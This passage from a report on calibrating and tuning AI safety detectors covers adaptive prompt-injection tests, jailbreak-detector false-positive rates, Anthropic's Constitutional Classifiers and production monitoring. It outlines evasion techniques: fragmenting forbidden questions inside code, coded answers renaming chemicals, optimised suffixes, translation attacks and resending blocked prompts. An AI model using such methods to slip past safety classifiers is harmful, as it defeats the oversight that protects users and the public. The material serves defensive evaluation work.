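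In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference an adaptive attacker makes. Their automated attacker revises the planted text over six rounds, based only on whether earlier attempts succeeded. They tested ten defences on five models. For GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, the results for four of the defences were as follows.

| Defence | Success rate of the fixed attack | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
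|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter filter the text the agent reads, while DRIFT mainly restricts what the agent can do. PIGuard looked like the best of the four against the fixed attack, but it did worse than ProtectAI and DRIFT against the adaptive attack. The size of the effect depends on the model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack raised the success rate against PIGuard only from zero to 4.6%.

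The defences also reduced the number of tasks agents completed. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut task completion without attacks by a quarter to a half on every model, and DRIFT cut it by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL, which tracks where information comes from and limits what the agent may do with it, was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. ROPE also tracks where information comes from and reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points, but some of the same researchers developed both ROPE and AutoDojo, so an independent test would be valuable.

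Some fixed attacks are now too weak to compare defences. The standard AgentDojo attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any control added to that model will appear to stop nearly every attack. An operator who doesn't also test the model without the control could mistake the model's own resistance for the control's effect.

An adaptive test must target the complete system, including the model, the detector and the response to a flag, with the control switched on. The tester also has to state what the attacker knows, and a cautious operator assumes that the attacker knows the detector and its threshold. The attacker in AutoDojo didn't know which defence was in place or what the user had asked for, so a better-informed attacker might do more damage. According to Ma and colleagues, earlier research found that attackers with full access to the model and knowledge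 of the defence could succeed more than 90% of the time against many published defences.

The test should state how many attempts the simulated attacker gets and report how success grows with that number. A stricter threshold may not stop a persistent attacker, but it can be worthwhile if it raises the number of attempts needed from five to 500 and the operator closes accounts after ten. If the control uses input noise, the tester should repeat each attack with fresh noise, since a real attacker can resend the same input.

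Testing with one adaptive method isn't enough, because that method may be a poor attack. With the same number of attempts, the best of four earlier adaptive methods succeeded against DataFilter in 5.7% of cases, less than half the rate of the fixed attack, while the newer method succeeded in 33.4%. Testers should therefore run several methods along with the fixed list, and count a case as a failure of the defence if any of them succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues counted this way in some of their tests. Testers should also check that each method works with the control off; otherwise, its failure with the control on doesn't show that the control stopped it.

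Attacks have to be adapted separately to each setting in the final comparison, because attacks developed against a threshold of 60 aren't adapted to a threshold of 40. This takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to eliminate most settings with fixed attacks and test only the rest with adaptive ones. The shortlist should include different kinds of control as well as different thresholds, because testing with fixed attacks can rank controls in the wrong order, as it did with PIGuard and DRIFT.

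## Whether tested settings hold in real use

Simulation shows how well a setting works only on inputs that the testers chose. In real use, customers may write differently from the people whose inputs are in the calibration set, attackers may try methods that no tester thought of, and the software around the model may differ from the test copy. Any of these can change the false-positive rate or the detection rate, even if the threshold stays the same. The published evidence is thin, but it suggests that false-positive rates carry over fairly well when the calibration set comes from real traffic, while detection rates are much harder to predict.

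### Curated prompts and real ones

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on one kind of harmless prompt and measured false positives on another. They used four open language models with seven or eight billion parameters, and four detectors that read signals from inside the model:

- MTK compares a prompt with 1,600 stored examples, half harmless and half malicious. It checks which examples are closest at each layer of the model and flags prompts whose pattern across layers is unusual.
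- GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's internal activity.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier of that activity, which the researchers trained on MTK's 1,600 examples.

They added a perplexity score for comparison. For each detector and model, they set the threshold so that 5% of 200 Dolly prompts exceeded it, then applied it to 500 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages real users sent to a chatbot. The table shows the share of these messages that each detector flagged.

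| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

A shop that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day and planned for 500 false alarms (5%) could get 2,720 from MTK. Some variation is normal with only 200 calibration prompts, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%, and 16 of the 20 rates are higher than that. On WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%.

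A larger set of Dolly prompts would probably not have helped, because the problem was their source. When the researchers calibrated MTK on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts, it produced fewer false positives than with the Dolly threshold. MTK's stored examples include 300 Dolly prompts, and the probe was trained on the same 300. The calibration set contained none of these, but its prompts came from the same collection and were similar enough to get low scores, which made the threshold too low. An operator can therefore set a threshold too low even when training and calibration examples are strictly separate, if both come from one source.

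That doesn't explain the perplexity score, which has no stored examples. Real users' messages are probably less regular than instructions written for a curated collection. Thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than thresholds set on Dolly did, and thresholds set on WildChat also worked better on ToxicChat than Dolly's did. An operator with no traffic yet would do better to set thresholds on somebody else's real traffic than on a curated set of instructions.

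### What recalibration costs

Using ToxicChat prompts to set the threshold lowered MTK's false-positive rate on new ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. It also raised the threshold, so MTK missed attacks it had caught before. Its average detection rate across twelve families of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. The linear probe's average detection rate fell from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna.

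The 96.5% was measured correctly, but with real users it comes with a false-positive rate of about 24%. Quoting it alongside the 5% from the Dolly prompts would describe an operating point that doesn't occur in real use.

Results also differ widely between attacks, which can't be seen from the averages. The next table gives some of MTK's results after recalibration. SAA wraps a forbidden request in a template and adds an optimised string of characters, the Zulu attack translates the request into Zulu, and AutoDAN evolves its own templates.

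| Attack | Model | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Llama 2 | 0.969 | 93.6% |
| AutoDAN | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| PAIR | Llama 2 | 0.936 | 76.8% |
| SAA | Llama 2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| SAA | Llama 3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Zulu | Llama 2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |

On Llama 2, MTK catches about seven times as many PAIR attacks as SAA attacks, even though its AUROC is slightly higher for SAA. Other detectors can also have a high AUROC but a low detection rate. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one large attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%.

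A 1% budget makes matters much worse. These are average detection rates over the twelve families.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
| Perplexity | 17.1% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 8.5% |

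The best result is 41.6%. MTK reached 36.9% on Vicuna, but with a false-positive rate of 2.0%, twice the budget. On Llama 3, MTK misses more than four attacks in five at this budget, despite an average AUROC of 0.962. The averages give an attack family with 19 prompts the same weight as one with 500, so an operator should reweight them to match the attacks it expects.

### An attack family just below the threshold

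The SAA result on Llama 2 shows that AUROC may not reflect how many attacks a detector catches at a given threshold. At one threshold, MTK caught 57 of the 500 SAA prompts and wrongly flagged 27 of the 500 harmless test prompts, a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At a slightly lower threshold, it caught all 500 SAA prompts and wrongly flagged 38 harmless ones (7.6%).

The 500 SAA prompts all make the same request and differ mainly in their added strings, which helps explain why their scores are so close together. With an AUROC of 0.942, a typical SAA prompt outscored about 94% of harmless prompts. A threshold that allows 5% false positives flags only inputs that outscore 95% of harmless prompts, so nearly all the SAA prompts fell just below it. If attack and harmless scores had followed bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, MTK would have caught about 73% of the attacks at a false-positive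 rate of 5.4%.

If all attacks were of this kind, the lower threshold would be better under the cost rule once K exceeded about 0.025 (2.2/88.6). But an operator who looks only at legitimate traffic can't know about the jump. The threshold also depends on which prompts are sampled for calibration. The ToxicChat calibration set had about 1,000 prompts, and by the Beta distribution, a 5% threshold set on that many usually has a true false-positive rate between about 3.7% and 6.4%. Another sample of users could have given a threshold with a very different detection rate for SAA. On Llama 3, the SAA scores lie further below the threshold, so a slightly lower threshold still wouldn't detect these attacks.

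To check that the result didn't depend on one request, Tehabsim and colleagues combined the SAA template and strings with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3. Without the added strings, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%. The strings thus hide the request from MTK, but they also make the text look odd. The perplexity score caught all of the original SAA prompts on three of the four models within a budget of about 1%, and a quarter of them on Vicuna.

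That is a good reason to run two different detectors, but they have to share the false-positive budget. If the system flags whatever either detector flags, its false-positive rate can be as high as the sum of their rates, so a 1% budget allows each detector 0.5%.

Some misses occur because the detector does not separate attacks from harmless prompts well. On Llama 3, the linear probe's AUROC for SAA was only 0.586, and HiddenDetect's was 0.090, so SAA prompts nearly always scored below harmless ones. Lowering the threshold in these cases would mostly add false alarms. A low detection rate is therefore a reason to reconsider the false-alarm budget if AUROC is high, but to use another detector if AUROC is low.

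### Examples that improve one score and worsen others

Another apparent remedy is to show the detector examples of the attack it misses. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with SAA-style prompts and set the threshold again for a 5% budget. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. Each cell gives the detection rate for SAA, followed by the average for the other eleven families.

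| Model | Original examples | Ordinary malicious prompts added | SAA-style prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.0% / 55.5% | 70.6% / 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% / 78.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 100% / 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% / 47.2% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% / 56.3% | 0.9% / 55.9% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new examples solved the SAA problem but lowered detection of other attacks by about six or seven percentage points. On Mistral they made everything worse, with detection of the other families falling to 9.5%. It is less clear that the new examples caused the loss on Llama 2, since the control swap lowered detection of the other families by about as much. Anyone who changes a detector's examples therefore has to retest detection of every attack family, including those the change did not target.

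When Tehabsim and colleagues randomly drew new sets of examples for MTK and kept the test prompts the same, SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The published version of MTK fixes the draw with a random seed for each model. Among 50 runs with different seeds, the published seed had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. The researchers draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose the seeds, but an operator who rebuilt the detector with newly drawn examples should expect a somewhat worse result.

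The study covers models from 2023 and 2024. The attackers used published jailbreaks without adapting them to the detectors, so determined attackers would probably do better. The researchers adapted GradSafe themselves for three models and HiddenDetect for all four, so the tables are a poor basis for ranking products. The detection rates count attack prompts whether or not the model would have given a harmful answer. When the researchers checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three contained harmful content that somebody could act on.

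### Refusals on Anthropic's live traffic

ToxicChat and WildChat are substitutes for data from a company's own users. Anthropic has published self-reported refusal rates from its own service in two papers about the classifiers that guard its Claude models.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design. One classifier reads the user's message, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Both learn from examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the prototype, the forbidden content concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

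Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype in a public test. An estimated 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. No submitted attack got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But at the settings tested, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too many refusals for anyone to deploy it. Its developers had put robustness first when they set the thresholds, so the high refusal rate doesn't mean that a false-positive target failed in use.

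Anthropic then added many more kinds of harmless content to the constitution, varied the training examples more and recalibrated the thresholds. It also built the classifiers from a smaller model to reduce computation. An improved version covering the same weapons topics refused about 1.74% of production traffic. A version for chemical weapons alone raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This version also raised the share of jailbreaks blocked from 14% to over 95% in tests using attack methods that were not in its training.

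For the chemical-weapons version, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers. They kept the pairs that added at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on longer WildChat conversations and stayed within looser 5% limits on two other sets, then chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks. The 0.38-point rise in production is within the 0.5-point limit, but it amounts to only 19 conversations, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

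*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems. The table shows their refusal rates on production traffic and the amount of computation they use relative to the first system. A serious breach is an attack that got usable answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Refusal rate | Computing cost | Serious breaches | Test queries |
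|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 0.038% | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Linear probe first, then probe and classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic set the thresholds of the first two systems, and of the larger classifier in the third, to flag 0.1% of WildChat. In production, all three systems refused less than that. These refusals include correct ones, so the false-positive rates must be lower. This is the best published sign that a threshold set on real users' prompts can stay within its target on a live service. But with the same target, the first system refused almost twice as often as the second, so an operator can't derive a general conversion from WildChat rates to rates on its own traffic.

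The paper's headline comparison, a drop from 0.38% to 0.05%, overstates the progress on refusals. The older figure was measured per conversation and under a different constitution, while the newer one was measured per query. In the paper's own table, the refusal rate fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%, and two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one. The large gain is in computation. The newest system adds 3.5% as much computation as the first one did, not 3.5% of what the model itself uses. If the first system added 23.7% to the model's computation, as measured in 2025, the newest would add less than 1%, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report this figure.

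The 0.050% comes from a month of shadow mode, ending on 1 January 2026. The system scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded what it would have refused, but didn't refuse anything.

Sharma and colleagues report a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers they compared it with. A chemistry teacher's harmless requests could therefore be flagged much more often than the 0.05% figure suggests.

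### Attacks that got past the classifiers

Anthropic redesigned the system because testers found attacks that the separate classifiers couldn't detect. In one kind, the attacker scatters fragments of a forbidden question through harmless material, such as the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to put them together. In another, the attacker tells the model to answer in code, with chemicals renamed as food flavourings, so that the answer looks like part of a conversation about food. No threshold solves this for a classifier that reads only the answer, because the answer contains little evidence of harm. The new classifier reads the answer together with the question.

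Such attacks often leave the attacker with worse answers from the model. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a test of difficult science questions, and its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. They take the difference between the two as a sign that attackers could find versions that do less damage.

The newest of the four systems works in two stages, like the safeguards on Fable 5.1. Its linear probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

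Cunningham and colleagues call the newest system the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to establish that. A system with the first one's breach rate, 13 in 695,000 queries, would average 3.7 breaches in 198,000 queries and have a 12% chance of at most one. The counts don't distinguish the three newer systems from each other. Queries also differ in the skill and effort behind them, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between tests.

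A clean test result can also mislead. No attack in the bounty programme for the third system got detailed answers to all eight questions. But experts outside the programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, against the same system with the same thresholds.

Anthropic's refusal rates are 10 to 30 times lower than the 1% budget at which Tehabsim's detectors caught fewer than half of attacks. The results are compatible because Anthropic's classifiers cover one narrow subject and learned from a large set of examples made for it, including jailbreaks, whereas Tehabsim's detectors have to recognise any jailbreak on any subject from a small set of examples. An operator that can say exactly which harm it wants to prevent has an easier detection problem.

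### The same drive in a simulator and on a track

Driving research offers the most direct comparisons between simulated and physical tests. It doesn't tune security controls, but it tests the assumption behind every simulation that the result would be the same in real use. SelfOracle's results, for example, come entirely from a simulator. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish false confidence, when a simulator fails to expose a real failure, from false alarms, when it produces failures that don't happen in reality. Of the 235 studies they reviewed, 132 compared simulated results with matching real ones. They warn that a more realistic picture doesn't by itself show that simulated and physical tests give the same result.

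In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran matching tests on a one-sixteenth-scale model car and on a simulated copy of the car and its track. They tested three driving networks, altering the camera images during the drive in 19 ways, each at five strengths. The table shows the number of laps in which the car never left the track.

| Change to the images | Simulated car | Physical car |
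|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 15 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| Blur | 21 of 75 | 13 of 75 |
| Weather effects | 4 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 18 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Lower resolution | 30 of 45 | 35 of 45 |

The car drove a similar number of clean laps in simulation (88) and on the track (79), but many of the paired laps had different results. On a scale that measures how badly and how early the car failed, the result was the same in 58% of the 285 pairs, worse in reality in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%.

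The top row suggests that a simulator can give a fair idea, at least on average, of how much a given amount of input noise reduces driving ability. The simulator was a poor guide to changes in brightness and contrast, with 11 more laps failing on the real track than in the simulator.

Stocco and colleagues attacked a self-driving car by adding a fixed pattern to its camera images, computed to push the car off the road. In 20 of 36 pairs of simulated and real-world tests, the outcome was equally severe, and in the other 16 it was worse in simulation. They suggest that the natural variability of real images disrupts the pattern, much as deliberate input noise would, and conclude that developers can reliably test such attacks in simulation alone.

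That conclusion is too strong. In 12 of the 20 matching pairs, both cars got the worst possible score, so the physical car couldn't have scored worse than the simulated one. The two cars also ran separately trained networks, which may explain some of the difference between them. The attack changed the images inside the computer, so the tests don't show how a car would respond to a misleading sign at the roadside.

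Simulation can still help an operator decide what to test physically. Of 86 tests that the simulated car passed, the physical car failed 25. Stocco and colleagues found that physically repeating only the half of these tests in which the driving network had been more uncertain in simulation would have exposed 21 of the 25 failures. They chose the uncertainty cutoff using the same data, so the method needs to be tested on new data.

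### Finding the part that differs

When test results differ from real-world results, it helps to know which part of the system is responsible. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) replaced the simulated parts of a test with real ones in stages. They started with a pure simulation, then had a physical model car respond to simulated sensors, then used the car's real sensors with virtual obstacles added to the images, and finally ran a fully physical test. One driving system steered by camera, and the other used LiDAR, which measures distances with light. The table gives the number of failed runs.

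| Course | Driving system | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car and sensors, virtual obstacles | Fully physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult obstacles | Camera | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Difficult obstacles | LiDAR | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | LiDAR | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

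For the camera system, the simulator predicted a failure on one course that didn't happen in reality and missed a real failure on the other. Using a real car with simulated sensors made the car's movements far more realistic but didn't correct these errors, whereas using real sensor data did. For the LiDAR system, Lambertenghi and colleagues also bypassed the sensors and gave the planner the obstacles' positions directly. The system then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, which indicates that the problem was in perception.

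The numbers are so small that a split as uneven as none against four would turn up about 8% of the time even if the LiDAR system had the same failure rate in simulation and in reality. The car was a small model on simple indoor tracks, and the simulator wasn't fully photorealistic, so the gap may differ in size for a full-size car.

The same method works for a chatbot. Suppose the shop's detector flags 5% of harmless messages in testing and 20% in use. The shop can run a sample of customer messages through the test copy. If the test copy also flags 20%, the customers' messages differ from the calibration set, and the shop should recalibrate. If it flags 5%, the cause is in the live system, which may, for example, add text to each message before it reaches the detector. If the detector catches a smaller share of attacks in use than in testing, the shop should run attacks from real use through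 the test copy, since recalibrating on customers' messages won't help against a new kind of attack.

A safeguard can fail in use even when its detector works correctly. In Anthropic's first public test, one attack seemed to defeat the prototype on every question. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but an error in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. A stricter threshold would have blocked more harmless requests without fixing the error.

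## Adjusting settings from production feedback

A setting that works well in its first month of production can stop working even if nobody changes it. The argument for continued tuning is that a setting is valid only for the conditions the operator fitted it to, and those conditions change as legitimate use shifts, attackers adapt, and developers update models and detectors. If this is right, an operator who sets a threshold once and leaves it will eventually not know its false-positive or detection rate.

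The last premise follows from exchangeability. A calibrated threshold's false-positive guarantee holds only while new legitimate inputs resemble the calibration set, and a measured detection rate applies only to attacks like the ones tested. The other three premises are factual claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### What changes after release

The evidence is weakest for changes in legitimate use. The thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set on curated prompts flagged far too many real users' messages, but this difference between curated prompts and real messages doesn't show that legitimate use changes over time. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, even bases a method on the assumption that legitimate traffic stays comparatively stable while attacks change quickly.

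A modest change in the mix of customers can raise the false-positive rate even if no individual customer writes any differently. If the shop's detector flags one in five bilingual customers and nobody else, the rate rises from 1% to 4% when bilingual customers grow from 5% to 20% of all customers.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that attacks change. The researchers assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month, and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, so attackers who adapt to it could cause a faster decline. The data are also old and partly simulated, since some of each day's attacks were drawn from a public website in proportion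 to users' votes, so they don't show how fast attacks change now.

Improving the detector helps more with a decline like this than changing the threshold. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on labels it had generated itself. This cut missed attacks from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which was at least as good as they would have done with human labels for every message.

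The strongest evidence concerns model updates. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on the internal activity of language models and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a later version but kept the same probe and threshold. Four of their 18 comparisons follow.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Detection rate | AUROC |
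|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, instruct | 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiple isn't exactly 15 because each multiple is an average of the ratios from many random splits. In the last row, the control became so lenient that it missed most attacks. AUROC alone would not have revealed either problem.

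An update can increase false alarms without changing AUROC. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. An update that raises every score by one standard deviation leaves the ranking, and therefore AUROC, unchanged. But the threshold is now only 1.33 standard deviations above the new average, so it flags 9% of harmless prompts.

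In the first phase of the study, where most updates turned a base model into one that follows instructions, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. Operators are more likely to encounter updates like those in the second phase, most of which replaced one instruction-following model with another. In that phase, the rate at least doubled in two of nine comparisons, fell by more than half in one and changed less in the other six. The phases also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference. These results support measuring the false-positive rate after every update, but not changing the threshold every time.

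### The case against frequent retuning

Every new threshold is an estimate, so changing it often can add errors. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports the size of such errors for detectors of watermarks (hidden marks in AI-generated output), which have the same calibration problem. Over 20 random splits of the data into parts of 200 and 800 examples, a threshold meant to give 5% false positives gave between 2.4% and 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about 1.7. A shop that recalibrated every week on 200 new messages would therefore see its false-positive rate rise and fall even if its customers had not changed.

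Operators can also retune in response to complaints. In the shop's example, the customer who pasted serial numbers has a score of 74 and is blocked at a threshold of 60. If she complains, the operator might raise the threshold to 75. Attackers won't report that the new threshold is too high, so the operator can't rely on complaints to find that out.

An operator can set conditions for each change, such as requiring the measured rate to differ from the budget by more than chance would explain. With a 1% budget, a detector that is exactly on target will usually flag between 12 and 29 of 2,000 legitimate messages, so a count in that range is no reason to change anything.

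The second condition is that the operator must test every proposed setting against a fixed set of attacks. At a threshold of 75, the shop's detector no longer catches the attack that scores 62, so its detection rate falls from 60% to 40%. The complaint may still be justified, because under the cost rule 75 is the better threshold when K is below 0.5. With the test, the operator knows how much protection the change gives up before making it.

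The operator also has to limit the total change across revisions. If each revision may lower the detection rate by one percentage point, 20 revisions can lower it by 20 points without breaking the rule. The operator therefore needs to compare each new setting with both the previous one and the last fully tested one.

A fixed set of attacks goes out of date, as the detector trained on one month of jailbreaks did. Operators can keep the old attacks so that results stay comparable, and report results on newly discovered attacks separately. With conditions like these, the objection is a reason to retune carefully, not to leave a threshold alone after its false-positive rate has changed fifteenfold.

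### From shadow mode to full enforcement

A new setting can be wrong in ways that stored prompts don't reveal, so operators release it in stages. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how Cisco, a networking and security company, does this for the detectors it sells. Each new version runs alongside the old one and never overwrites it. The sequence takes days to weeks:

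1. Engineers run both versions on a large collection of stored prompts and examine the differences.
2. The new version runs in shadow mode on live traffic.
3. Customers move to the new version gradually.
4. The old version stays available, so the company can switch back at once.

A version advances only after operators check how it changes the false-positive rate at the chosen threshold, the detection rate and the share of all inputs flagged.

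Shadow mode is efficient because reviewers need to read only the messages on which the old and new settings disagree. If the old setting flags 1,000 of 100,000 messages, the new one flags 1,500, and both flag 800 of the same messages, the new setting adds 700 flags and drops 200. Harmless messages among the 700 are new false positives, and attacks among the 200 are new misses. The settings agree on the other 99,100 messages, so those don't affect the comparison.

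Shadow mode can't show how people respond to being blocked, because it blocks nobody. A customer might rephrase the question, call the shop or leave, and an attacker might start testing variations. Enforcing the setting on a small share of traffic reveals some of these reactions while limiting the damage.

The size of that share determines how quickly the shop can detect a problem. If it enforces the new setting on 1,000 customer messages a day and expects 1% false positives, it should see about ten a day. It might decide to stop the release if it sees 17 or more in a day, which would happen by chance on only about 3% of days if the true rate were 1%. If the true rate were 2%, the shop would have about a 78% chance of reaching 17 on the first day.

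Assigning whole accounts to the old or new setting is safer than assigning individual messages. Random assignment by message lets attackers resend a blocked prompt until it gets through, as does breaking ties at random.

Some products include these stages. According to Cisco's *Tuning* documentation for its DefenseClaw guard, observe mode records alerts without blocking, and action mode enforces the guard's decisions. By default, action mode blocks findings rated high or critical and only raises an alert for medium ones.

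Rolling back to the earlier version removes new false positives but can also reopen a gap that the new version closed. It helps to decide beforehand which measurements will trigger a rollback and who can order one. For urgent attacks, Swanda and colleagues use hand-written text patterns because their effect on legitimate traffic is easier to predict than a retrained model's. These patterns also go through checks but reach customers sooner.

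### Complaints and random audits

Operators hear more about wrongful blocks than about missed attacks, because successful attackers don't report what they did. In the million-request example, the detector blocks 9,999 legitimate users and misses ten attacks. If one in ten blocked users complains, the operator receives about 1,000 complaints. It may hear nothing about the ten attacks, or learn of one only months later, when a customer discovers that somebody has her address.

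At 1,000 false alarms per missed attack, the false alarms and the missed attacks do almost the same total harm here. An operator that judges by the complaints it receives will still conclude that the control is much too strict and raise the threshold. Complaints will then fall, which looks like an improvement even if the number of missed attacks has doubled.

Random audits correct this bias. The operator draws unflagged messages at random, and reviewers decide which were attacks. Suppose a new jailbreak gets 500 attacks a week past the shop's detector, among about 99,000 unflagged messages. An audit of 1,000 messages would find about five. The audit covers one in 99 unflagged messages, so the operator estimates that it missed about 495 attacks. With only five finds, this estimate is rough, and the true number could be anywhere from about 160 to 1,160. But the chance of finding none is below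 1%, so the operator would almost certainly learn that it had a problem.

The same weighting applies to complaints. If one in ten wrongly blocked customers complains, each complaint represents ten wrongly blocked customers. The operator can estimate that proportion by also auditing a random sample of flagged messages, since the sample includes those who didn't complain.

Audits tell us much less about rare attacks, for the same reason that the base rate is hard to estimate. An audit that found no attacks in 1,000 messages would still be compatible with up to 300 missed attacks a week.

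Reviewers can find more attacks by reading more of the messages that scored just below the threshold. Swanda and colleagues sample both detections and near-misses, favoring those that are risky, novel or likely to affect customers. Such a sample over-represents suspicious messages, so to estimate the total number of attacks, the operator has to record each message's chance of selection and weight the message by the inverse of that chance. If reviewers read 10% of near-misses and 0.5% of other messages, each attack they find counts as 10 in the first group and 200 in the second.

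Reviewers who read only near-misses would not see the attacks with the lowest scores. The polite message from the supposed employee scores 11, far below any near-miss, so they could find it only by sampling from the full range of scores.

Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the estimate of missed attacks. If reviewers wrongly label 1% of harmless messages as attacks, an audit of 1,000 messages produces about ten false finds, which after weighting add almost 1,000 nonexistent attacks to the estimate. A second person should therefore check every find before it influences a threshold.

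Piet and colleagues offer an automated way to search unflagged traffic. Their method separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, attaches it to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the continuously retrained detector missed 0.2%. However, it found some new kinds of attack that the retrained detector missed, so it is a useful source of cases for reviewers.

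### A rule for small corrections

With confirmed labels, the operator can adjust a threshold after every legitimate message instead of waiting for a review. Gibbs and Candès developed a method of this kind for predictions in changing conditions. Adapted to a detector with scores from 0 to 1, it becomes

threshold_new = threshold + γ(e − α)

Here α is the false-positive budget, γ controls the size of each step, and e is 1 if the detector flagged a confirmed legitimate input and 0 if it let the input through.

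With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495 and each correct pass lowers it by 0.0005. Since 99 passes cancel one false alarm, the threshold stops drifting when one legitimate input in 100 triggers a false alarm. If customers start writing more unusually, false alarms become more frequent and the threshold rises until the rate returns to one in 100.

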